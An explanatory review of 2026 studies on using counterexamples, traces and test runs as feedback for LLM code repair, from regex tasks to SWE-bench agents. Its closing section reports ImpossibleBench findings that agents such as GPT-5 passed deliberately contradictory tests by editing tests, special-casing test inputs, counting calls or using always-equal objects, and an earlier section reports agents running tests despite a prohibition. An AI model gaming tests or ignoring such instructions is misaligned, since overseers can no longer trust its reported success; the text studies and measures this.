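A counterexample is an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested counterexample feedback on regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had to turn 30 English descriptions into regexes. For each task, the evaluator used a reference regex to produce 12 strings that the answer should accept and 12 that it should reject. After a failure, the message contained up to two strings the model's regex had wrongly accepted and up to two it had wrongly rejected.

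| Feedback, up to four attempts | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | 5 |
| Number of failed strings | 7 |
| General request to correct the regex | 8 |
| Counterexamples | 27 |

The loops with weaker feedback had the same limit of four attempts and used slightly more of them on average, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

One description in the study asks for a "lower-case letter or letter, seven or more times". The model's regex was

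`.*[a-zA-Z]{7,}.*`

where `[a-zA-Z]{7,}` means seven or more letters in a row and each `.*` allows any other characters around them. A string such as `abcdefg!` is a counterexample, because the regex accepts it despite the exclamation mark. After feedback of this kind, the model removed both wildcards:

`[a-zA-Z]{7,}`

In another repair in the study, the model apparently learned from the counterexamples what the reference regex accepts, which seems to differ from the description. The description was "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model first wrote `.*dog.*|\S`, which accepts any text containing "dog" or any single visible character. After seeing counterexamples, it wrote `dog|[A-Za-z0-9_]`, which rejects "hotdog" even though that word contains "dog". Such mismatches between description and reference may be one reason the model solved only five tasks at first, although its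 first regexes handled 71% of the strings correctly on average.

The counterexamples came from the same 24 strings that decided success, so three messages with four strings each can reveal half of them. In a longer run with up to seven attempts, the model solved all 30 tasks by this measure. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for new strings on which the model's regex and the reference disagreed, and allowed up to two more repairs. Only 23 of the 30 regexes passed this check.

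*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness by checking exactly whether two regexes accept the same strings, so a model can't succeed by fitting only the examples it has seen. The tasks had no English description, and the model had to infer the regex from strings labelled as accepted or rejected. On the hardest groups of two benchmarks, giving the model counterexamples instead of randomly chosen strings raised success from 3.2% to 23.8% and from 38.9% to 68.5%. Having the model also reflect on its errors and check its regex against all earlier counterexamples raised success to 38.1% and 74.1%.

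Liu and colleagues also grouped similar counterexamples into a single pattern, such as `S[0-9]#run` for `S2#run`, `S8#run` and eight others. On one set of fairly hard regexes, this raised success from 52.4% to 76.2%. A pattern shows which characters can vary without changing the result, so it narrows down the cause of the failure more than a single string does.

### Pointing to the fault

Counterexamples show that a result is wrong but don't show which line caused it. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, describe this gap with information theory. Let L be the faulty line, b the verdict, y the program's output and τ the full trace of its intermediate values. Then

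I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I is the number of bits by which a piece of feedback reduces uncertainty about the faulty line. The order follows because the trace determines the output, and the output determines the verdict for a given test. No step can add information about the fault. If all 32 lines of a program are equally suspect, finding the faulty one takes 5 bits, and a verdict provides at most one.

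The inequality limits what a message can reveal, but a model may not use everything the message reveals. To test this, Adnan and Kuhn ran an ordinary repair loop with four Qwen2.5 models and collected the tasks for which the program still failed a test after five repairs. On those tasks, they compared six fresh attempts without feedback to a new six-attempt loop that added the program's actual intermediate values as comments next to each line.

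| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical tasks using many libraries) | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 449 | 29 | 22 |

On BigCodeBench, the trace also cut unchanged resubmissions from 28% in the ordinary loop to 8%. But including traces for every failed test, instead of only the first, lowered the number of solved tasks from 299 to 261.

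On LiveCodeBench, the difference in results between giving the model a trace and having it make a fresh attempt could be due to chance. Some of the benchmark's tests are hidden and return only a verdict, with no trace, but traces didn't help on the public tests either. Adnan and Kuhn argue that a trace can expose a slip in the code, but when the whole algorithm is wrong, the trace only shows that algorithm running as written.

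*FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds the program's most suspicious line to the usual test results in the repair prompt. A small separate model finds this line by ranking the lines of the failed program by how suspicious they look. One of its clues is how confident the language model was when it wrote each part, since models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. In a check on 100 failed programs, the top-ranked line was the faulty one in 67.

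With GPT-4o-mini, adding the line raised the score from 50.3% to 54.9% on LiveCodeBench (8 more tasks) and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench (54 more tasks). Leaked answers can't easily explain the improvement, because the feedback came only from public tests and the scores came from hidden tests. But Yao and colleagues didn't try a randomly chosen line as a placebo, and any instruction to look at one particular place might help a model stop repeating itself.

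Their example does not rule out this possibility. The problem lists foods, each with a calorie count and an amount of one of three vitamins. The program has to choose foods within a calorie budget so that the lowest vitamin total is as high as possible. The model's first program built a separate table for each vitamin and compared the three tables at the same calorie count. Suppose the budget is 10 calories and there are three foods, one per vitamin, each with 10 calories and 5 units of its vitamin. Only one food fits, so the correct answer is 0, but the program returns 5 because it lets each vitamin use the whole budget.

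FLARE flagged the line that creates the tables, and the model switched to a different method that passed. But the fault is in the final comparison, which should divide the budget among the tables. Creating separate tables is a valid start because each food contains only one vitamin. Flagging that line may still have helped by making the model reconsider its whole approach.

Many errors have no single faulty line. Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that still failed after FLARE. They attributed 253 of the failures to the model's inability to find the right algorithm or carry out the necessary reasoning, and another 88 to misreading the task.

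### What failed tests give away

Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed messages show the model some of the tests that decide its score. Four messages with two failed tests each can reveal up to eight. The researchers didn't check the final programs on additional tests, so Sonnet's 97.5% on HumanEval Pro may include programs that fit the revealed tests but fail on other inputs.

If a task description is vague, a test may be the model's only way to learn a requirement, so using information from the test isn't necessarily cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes between programs that copy values from the visible tests and honest attempts that fail to generalise, and notes that failing hidden tests doesn't by itself prove cheating.

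Revealing tests also makes independent attempts an incomplete baseline for detailed feedback, because in Seq@K only the repair attempts see tests. A fairer control would put a few tests in the prompt from the start and then allow five independent attempts. The difference could be large. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, putting the full tests in the first prompt let models pass 213 to 230 more tasks before any repair. Some of the 13 to 64 points that failed tests added over independent attempts in Seq@K would therefore probably appear without a repair loop.

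Published scores often don't show this difference. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, point out that when test output is returned to the model, the test provides information for making the repair as well as checking it. Two systems scored on the same benchmark may therefore have worked on quite different tasks.

Hiding the contents of the tests only partly solves the problem. Ahmed and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix real software bugs, using visible tests that a model had written from the bug reports. Of the 229 fixes that passed their visible test on the first attempt, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers then ran a repair loop on fixes that had failed their visible test, which produced 22 that passed, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. The repaired bugs may have been harder, which would explain some of the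 higher failure rate.

When the researchers withheld the visible tests and other debugging information from the model and returned only a pass or fail verdict, the loop produced 14 fixes that passed the visible tests, but 8 of them failed the hidden tests. The model couldn't copy an expected value it had never seen, but the loop still continued until a program passed, and some wrong programs can pass a weak test.

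## Contest problems with time and memory limits

A program for a contest problem can give the right answer on every input and still fail, because it must also stay within time and memory limits. One task in *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, is to count the triples (a, b, c) of numbers from 1 to N for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. A model wrote a program that checks every triple, which takes 10¹⁵ checks when N = 100,000.

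If a + b and b + c are multiples of K, so is their difference a − c, so a and c leave the same remainder when divided by K. By the same argument, b leaves that remainder too. Twice the shared remainder must also be a multiple of K, so the remainder is 0 or, if K is even, K/2. The fast method therefore only has to count the numbers with each of these remainders, cube the counts and add the results. For N = 3 and K = 2, one number has remainder 0 and two have remainder 1, so the answer is 1³ + 2³ = 9.

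A small edit cannot turn the first program into the second, and a time-limit error contains no hint of the arithmetic.

### A message for each verdict

Zhang and Kothari gave four models one attempt at each of 450 LeetCode problems, in Python and in Java. They then picked the 32 problems that the models had failed most often, 26 of them rated hard, and ran a loop of up to ten rounds on those. Each verdict had its own message:

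| Verdict | Information about the failure | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | Error message | Fix the code with this information |
| Runtime error | Error message | Fix the code with this information |
| Wrong answer | Failed test, expected output, actual output | None |
| Time limit exceeded | None beyond the verdict | Optimize the algorithm's time complexity |
| Memory limit exceeded | None beyond the verdict | Optimize its space complexity |

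The advice about time complexity can also help before any code has failed. When Zhang and Kothari added it to the first prompt for 200 problems with large inputs, all four models had fewer time-limit failures in Java.

### The gain on the hardest problems

The table gives first-attempt scores in percent, with Python before Java. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

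| Model | All 450 problems | The 32 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 89.1 / 87.3 | 31.3 / 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.2 / 75.1 | 6.3 / 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4 / 71.6 | 9.4 / 12.5 |

Within ten rounds, DeepSeek-R1 went from solving none of the 32 problems to solving about 69% of them. o4-mini also kept improving from round to round, while the other two models mostly stopped improving after one or two repairs.

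Choosing problems because models failed them inflates the later gain, because some of those failures were bad luck on problems the model had a fair chance of solving. The table shows signs of this. R1 beat V3 by about 11 points on the full set, yet V3 solved three or four of the hardest problems and R1 solved none. If R1 had an 11% chance of solving each of these problems on any attempt, ten blind retries would solve 1 − 0.89¹⁰ of them, which is also 69%. Zhang and Kothari ran no blind retries, so the feedback could account for much of R1's gain or very little of it.

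Two details of the set-up make the figure even less certain. The first attempts in the table used a temperature of 0.1, while the loop used 0.9. The 69% is also the best result from several decoding settings, the worst of which gave 56%.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, include the missing comparison for another kind of contest problem. In their 322 problems, part of the input is hidden, and the program has to find it out by sending a limited number of queries to a judge program. These are the percentages solved:

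| Model | First attempt | Five rounds with feedback | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 36.0 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.0 | 22.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 5.0 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Independent attempts won for all five.

### What counts as a fix

Zhang and Kothari also counted how often the models fixed each kind of error:

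| Verdict | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | No such errors | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Runtime error | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |
| Memory limit exceeded | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

A program counts as "fixed" here if the next version passes more tests, even if that version still fails with the same verdict. This definition makes compile errors look easier to fix, because a program that doesn't compile passes no tests, so any revision that passes even one counts as a fix. A program that already passes 99% of the tests has much less room to improve.

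The low repair rate for Java runtime errors is based on only 17 cases. GPT-4.1-mini produced ten of them and fixed none, while the other models fixed four of their seven. The memory figures are based on even fewer cases.

Wrong answers and exceeded time limits make up 95% of errors, so those rows are more reliable. Across both languages, the reasoning models fixed 56% of their wrong answers and the other two models fixed 27%. The gap is much smaller for time limits, at 23% and 18%. Reasoning may help mainly when the error message contains useful information, or slow algorithms may be harder to replace. *OJBench* (2025), another benchmark of contest problems, also reports that repair kept raising the pass rate but that the model struggled with time limits.

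Feedback can also replace one kind of failure with another. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the published failure shares imply that GPT-5.2's wrong answers fell from 92 to 65 over five rounds, its format errors in the exchange with the judge from 21 to 4, and its time-limit failures from 9 to 5, while its crashes rose from 2 to 14.

### A wrong answer and a timeout

Zhang and Kothari trace two problems in detail. In the first, the program has to raise the numbers in a list until they are all equal, at the lowest total cost. It can raise one number by 1 at one cost, or two different numbers by 1 each at another. When raising a pair costs little, a target above the largest number can lower the total, because more of the steps can then be paired.

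o4-mini's first Python program failed on the list 55, 52, 29, 11, where a single step costs 18 and a pair costs 2. The costs for several targets are:

| Target | Pairs | Single steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 29 | 15 | 328 |
| 62 | 50 | 1 | 118 |
| 63 | 52 | 1 | 122 |
| 64 | 54 | 1 | 126 |

The lowest target at which the smallest number needs no more steps than the others combined is 63. The program tried only 63 and 64, so it returned 122. The feedback gave the correct answer, 118, which requires a target of 62.

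The second program tried the threshold and the target below it, but no longer tried the one above. It failed on the input 60, 19, 53, 31, 57, where the threshold is 61 and the best target is 62. Going by the code in the paper, the first program would have passed this test, so the repair had introduced a new error. The third program tried all three targets and passed every test, up from 98.3% for the first program and 99.1% for the second.

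The second problem, "Longest Special Path II", asks for a path in a tree. DeepSeek-R1's Java program moved a marker along the current path at each node and later moved it back one step at a time. If the tree is a single chain of n nodes, moving the marker back can take n steps at each node, or about n² in total. By round six the model had replaced these backward steps with a list of changes to undo, but the list can also have n entries at each node.

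All ten programs exceeded the time limit. The fifth passed 99.85% of the tests, and the other nine passed 99.56%. Under the paper's definition, the timeout in round four therefore counts as fixed, even though the fifth program also timed out and the sixth fell back to 99.56%.

o4-mini received a new input and a correct answer after each failure, while R1 received the same two sentences every time. The examples also differ in model, language and problem, so they can't show how much the message mattered.

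R1 repeated itself even with its whole history in the prompt, but history may still help on average. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) added advice from a second model to each message and tested the loop with and without the earlier conversation. With the conversation kept, the models solved four or five more of 47 contest problems and were less likely to repeat the same kind of failure. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance. On the full set of 367 problems, GPT-5 solved 39 at first and between 85 and 90 after three repairs, again without a blind-retry comparison.

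### Training a model to use feedback

In 2024, Gehring and colleagues tried to train the skill of repair directly. Their method, reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF), has a model work through many contest problems and makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The model gets up to three attempts per problem, with its earlier programs and their messages in the prompt. The messages come from public tests, usually just one per problem. The attempt ends when a program passes these or the third one fails, and hidden tests then help decide the reward r:

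- +1 if the final program passes every test
- −1 if it fails any test
- −0.2 for each response without valid code

To keep the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, they subtract a penalty:

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the model now gives its response, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is 0.05.

The table compares equal budgets of three attempts and one submission on 165 problems from CodeContests:

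| Model | Independent attempts | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, the models scored about as well with independent attempts as with feedback, but after training they scored 6 to 10 points higher with feedback. The temperature of 0.2 probably lowered the scores for independent attempts, but at temperature 1.0 the trained models still did better with feedback for the same number of programs. Five rounds of feedback worked best, and ten gave no further improvement.

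Some of the 70B model's improvement came from practice at contest problems. Gehring and colleagues trained another copy with the same reward but only one attempt per problem. That copy scored 32.9% in the three-round loop, about 5 points above the untrained model and 7 below the one trained with feedback.

When given placebo messages from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, and the drop grew with more rounds. But the chance that at least one of ten runs of the loop succeeded fell only slightly, because the models still wrote a series of different programs and some were right. The untrained models often resubmitted nearly the same code, so training had taught the models both to use the messages and to vary their programs.

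The trained models wrote fewer wrong answers at first but exceeded the time limit more often. They also became better at recovering from timeouts. One task was to find the largest remainder a mod b when a and b both lie between l and r. The 70B model's first program used a formula that was off by one for even r. Its second tried every b from l to r, which would take about two minutes on a range of a billion numbers. The error message gave the test input and "Execution took too long". The third program sets b to ⌊r/2⌋ + 1, or to l if that is larger, and prints r mod b. For l = 8 and r = 26, this gives 26 mod 14 = 12. The repair succeeded, but the model didn't have to invent a faster algorithm after the timeout, since its first program contained almost the same formula.

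Later work found a smaller advantage for feedback. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters on its own failed programs, then compared ways of spending up to 16 attempts:

| Method | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.4 | 61.6 | 59.8 |
| Blind retries until the public tests pass | 74.3 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
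| Repair with feedback until the public tests pass | 74.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| Repair that continues after the public tests pass | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64.7 |

Blind retries and ordinary repair performed about equally well, and neither can correct an error that the public tests miss. The method in the last row has the model recheck its program even after it passes and start over after four failures in a row, so its extra gain doesn't come from error messages alone. Training on repair also improved first attempts. The same model trained without the failed programs scored lower, at 67.0%, on a single attempt at LiveCodeBench v5.

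Systems that aim for medals combine feedback with large numbers of attempts. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) writes up to 200 programs per round for up to five rounds. In each round, it builds a varied selection by repeatedly adding the program least similar to those already chosen, submits the selection to the evaluator, and uses the results in the next round's prompts. The feedback gives scores for parts of the problem in the International Olympiad in Informatics, but only pass or fail in the ICPC, a university contest.

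### Predicting the result instead of running the program

Running a program can be slow or require software that is hard to install. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a program will print and used the prediction as feedback.

Researchers recorded the line-by-line execution of about 30 million Python functions and used another model to turn the records into plain-language explanations. After training on these, the models practised predicting the output of contest programs, earning +1 for each correct prediction and −1 for each wrong one. After this training, CWM, an open model from Meta, predicted the output of its own CodeContests programs with 80.2% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the official version.

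In the loop, the model first writes a program. Given a separate prompt, it predicts the program's output for each public test without seeing the correct output, which might bias the prediction. A third prompt shows the correct and predicted outputs side by side, and the model either submits the program or rewrites it. CWM could write up to ten programs per problem but used 3.3 turns on average.

| CWM version | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
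|---|---|---|
| Trained only to solve problems, one attempt | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Loop with predicted execution | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Loop with real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted execution produced about half the gain of real execution, partly because the model broke some programs that were already correct. On CodeContests, the loop with predictions fixed a wrong program in 10.4% of runs and broke a correct one in 5.0%.

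The training was essential. When Maimon and colleagues ran the same loop with Qwen3-32B, which lacked it, the model's score fell by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 points on LiveCodeBench. In the earlier Self-Debugging experiments, Codex also lost accuracy when it judged its own programs without running them.

Predictions were even more useful for choosing among independent attempts. CWM wrote ten programs, predicted their outputs on the public tests and submitted the one with the most predicted passes. This beat the repair loop but always required ten programs. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the loop keeps fixing one solution when it should explore others, which is another case of the anchoring problem.

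The paper's worked example shows that the method can miss time and memory problems. The task is to decide whether someone typing a string s could end up with a string t by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. The model's program kept a list of every string that could be on the screen, but it ignored the option of pressing Backspace on an empty screen. The model predicted "NO" for all four cases in the public test, found that two should be "YES", and removed the faulty condition. The paper counts the repaired program as a success, but the number of possible strings can grow exponentially with the length of s, so the program could run out of time or memory on a long input. The feedback contains only predicted output, so it doesn't show whether the program would exceed either limit.

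## Repository bugs with and without test runs

Unlike the fixed loops above, a coding agent decides what to run. It works in one long session with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands, and it reads each command's output before choosing the next step. If it can't run the project, it can still reread and revise its changes. Researchers can therefore remove execution feedback without preventing the agent from revising.

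Most such experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the code from before the developers' fix. The agent gets the report and the code. Its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, including some that failed before the developers' fix and others that check that everything else still works.

### Test runs in public records

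In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first studied 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench. Across 15 pairings of model and agent software, agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task. GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.0 in the simple mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 18.7 in the OpenHands agent. The number of runs depends on the software as well as the model, since Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 10.5 in one agent and 15.9 in another.

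About 58% of the runs succeeded, meaning the tests passed or the command ended without an error. Runs late in a session succeeded more often than early ones, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents' understanding improves. But agents often run code early on to reproduce the bug, when a failure is the intended result, and this is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise.

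### The same bugs with execution restricted

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues took the first 100 bugs from each of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that engineers had checked for faults). Three agents tried to fix each bug once under each of five conditions, for a total of 3,000 repair attempts. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a much weaker model.

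In the strictest condition, the prompt forbade running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. Two other conditions limited the agent to one test run and three test runs, respectively. A fourth asked it to keep the cost of each run in mind, and the last set no limit. The table shows the percentage of bugs solved.

| Agent and subset | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | No limit |
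|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, unlimited execution added 1.25 points on average.

The budget columns are hard to interpret because nothing enforced the budgets. With a budget of one, Claude Code still attempted about six test runs per bug, and OpenCode attempted 11 to 13, roughly as many as with no limit. OpenCode did best with a budget of one mainly because it submitted a change for about 75 bugs in 100, compared with about 53 with no limit. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output had been filling up the model's limited memory. That explanation doesn't fit well with OpenCode's similar number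 of runs in both conditions, and the wording of the prompt may have mattered more.

The savings depended on the agent. Without execution, Claude Code used an average of 56% fewer tokens per bug on Lite (69,000, down from 158,000) and 62% fewer on Verified (63,000, down from 167,000). Its time per bug fell from 17 minutes to 9 on Lite and from 21 to 10 on Verified. Codex, which ran far fewer tests to begin with, used 13% fewer tokens on Lite and 1% fewer on Verified, and saved little or no time. An agent that never runs the project also doesn't need a working installation, which someone would otherwise have to maintain for every project and version.

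### Did the agents obey?

When the prompt forbade test runs, Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 per bug, while Codex almost never attempted any. About half of Claude Code's attempts returned a usable pass or fail result.

To see whether these runs explained the result, Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified experiment with Claude Code's test commands blocked by the tool itself. It solved 63 of the 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run tests. On the 84 Verified bugs where Claude Code had obeyed the original instruction, it solved 61.9% without execution and 66.7% with it. Running code therefore improved the result on Verified by 3, 4 or almost 5 points, depending on how strictly the ban is enforced.

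None of the differences between no execution and unlimited execution is statistically significant, but with 100 bugs this is weak evidence that execution makes no difference. On Verified, Claude Code solved nine bugs only with execution and six only without it. Its 95% confidence intervals are 54 to 73% without execution and 57 to 75% with it. Because both scores come from the same bugs, it is better to calculate the gain from the fifteen bugs on which the results differed, which gives a range of about −5 to +11 percentage points.

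Across 400 pairs of runs, the two commercial agents together solved 21 bugs only with execution and 16 only without it. Pooling their results narrows the range for the gain from execution to about −2 to +4 points, if the pairs count as independent. Lin and colleagues set out to show that any difference was smaller than 5 points in either direction. A formal test confirmed this in only one of the table's six rows, Codex on Verified. A large benefit looks unlikely for these agents on these bugs, but a benefit of two or three points is quite possible.

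### Why running code changed so little

The commercial agents made only one edit in 54 to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code.

They also rarely needed to run code to find the right file. On bugs that an agent solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the correct files over 95% of the time in either condition. On such bugs, Claude Code made 164 runs to reproduce the problem before its first edit, and only 80 produced anything that could help locate it, such as a file name or line number. Many of the others stopped at an installation error or reported only that everything had passed.

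After the edit, running a test could still help by showing that the fix is wrong. But the agent usually doesn't have the tests that decide the score, so it has to choose or write its own. Lin and colleagues looked at the bugs that an agent failed to fix both with and without execution. Claude Code had tested its change on 80 of these bugs, and at least one of its tests had passed on 65 of them (81%). Codex had tested its change on 52, and at least one of its tests had passed on all of them.

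One passing run is an easy standard to meet, since the same agent may have seen other tests fail. Some of the passing runs may also have checked nothing. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test files that five models wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and only five that check one. A script that prints a wrong value still ends without an error, and Lin and colleagues count that as a success. Printing can still be useful because the agent reads the output, but the agent has to notice that the value is wrong.

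Chen and colleagues also changed how often agents wrote new test files, by adding instructions to the prompt. These are the numbers of bugs solved out of 500:

| Model | Instruction | Usual prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 |

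GPT-5.2 normally wrote test files on only 2.4% of the tasks. When told to write them, it did so on nearly every task and used 20% more output tokens. It solved 27 bugs that it had failed to solve before but failed on 27 that it had solved, so its total did not change. Kimi used half as many input tokens without new test files but solved 13 fewer bugs. None of the changes is significant, and the agents could still run the project's existing tests. Even so, both models told to stop writing tests did slightly worse, as did all three of Lin and colleagues' agents on Verified without execution.

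### Bugs that the models may remember

A model that has already seen the developers' fix doesn't need to run anything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives strong evidence that models have seen some of these fixes. GPT-5.2, the model Codex used in the restricted-execution experiment, received a task's identifier and a few words of its description. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other fixes.

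Lin and colleagues offer two arguments against memory as the explanation. First, the changes an agent wrote with and without execution were identical for only 24% of bugs with Claude Code and 1% with Codex. This rules out word-for-word recall in most cases, but a model could remember where a bug is and roughly how the developers fixed it, and still write the change differently each time.

Their second argument is that execution didn't help OpenCode either, although its model finished training before Verified appeared. But Verified is a subset of the original SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, and the developers' fixes were public before that. OpenCode also solved so few bugs, 6 to 14% with either no execution or unlimited execution, that execution had little room to show an effect.

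Flawed tasks in the benchmark would also hide a benefit from running tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the bug report. An agent could fix the bug, test the fix thoroughly and still fail the hidden tests. Some of the patches that passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's probably failed for this reason, and running more code wouldn't have helped.

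Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified bugs by how many separate places the developers had changed, and found no steady pattern in how much execution helped. They conclude that feedback doesn't become more useful as bugs become more complex. Where the fix touched four or more places, Claude Code solved more bugs without execution (six, or 46%) than with it (three, or 23%), but that group contains only 13 bugs.

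### Better tests and newer models

If poor tests are the weak point, better ones should make execution more useful. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ExecCritic* by having a second agent write the tests. When one agent writes both the fix and the test, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong. For example, if a function fails only on an empty list, an agent that overlooks this will fix some other case, test that case, and see the test pass.

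In one system, a test agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing the fix. The test must fail on the original code, and after that it can't be changed. A repair agent then writes a fix. If the test still fails, the repair agent gets the test output and can revise its fix up to five times.

One example comes from Django, where the code had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only under `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. The independent test used an empty list and failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`, and the test passed.

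The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved with tests from different sources. The official tests are the benchmark's hidden tests, so that column shows what feedback could achieve with tests that no real user would have. SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark that OpenAI recommends in place of Verified.

| Repair model and benchmark | No independent test | Test by Qwen3.5 | Test by GPT-5.6 | Official test |
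|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Verified | 81.5 | not tried | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, Pro | 61.6 | not tried | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

In the Qwen row, GPT-5.6's tests raised the score, while Qwen's own tests lowered it. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because the repair model and the limit on revisions are the same in the last three columns. The tests differ greatly in quality. GPT-5.6's test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix for 87.8% of the tasks, compared with only 22.2% for Qwen's. When a correct fix fails a wrong test, the repair agent receives an error message for code that needed no repair, and its next edit may break that code.

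Tests this poor seem to be common when models get no special help in writing them. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system for fixing reported bugs, found that 13% of tests were correct when a model simply wrote them from the bug report, and 23 to 46% were correct after several rounds of refinement. It also reports that imperfect tests still improve results, whereas Qwen's tests did not.

The gains over the first column are less certain, because Tao and colleagues didn't run blind retries with the same budget. The gain on Pro may be small because the independent tests cover too little. Each one concentrates on one behaviour, while the typical Pro task has three official tests that the original code fails, compared with one on Verified. With official tests as feedback, GPT-5.6 gained almost 12 points on Pro, so it could use feedback well when the tests were right.

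Human-written tests can also help when agents handle a series of requests in the same project. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), success was 4 to 5 points higher for both GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 when the project still contained the human-written tests for earlier requests. These tests check that older features still work, but they also count towards the score for the next request, so the agents could see part of what they would be graded on.

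### Passing visible tests without solving the task

Showing an agent the tests creates the opposite problem, because the agent can then make them pass without solving the task. Such cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks, where a correct program and one that only games the tests can both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. An agent that follows the description must fail, so every pass counts as cheating.

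Each task had two versions. In the one-off version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might expect `f(2)` to return 5 when the description implies 4. In the conflicting version, the wrong test appears alongside the right one. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their prompt told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape their code to pass it. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short contest problems in the one-off version, it passed only 2.9%.

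Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test's input, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time. A few replaced a number with an object that compares as equal to any value.

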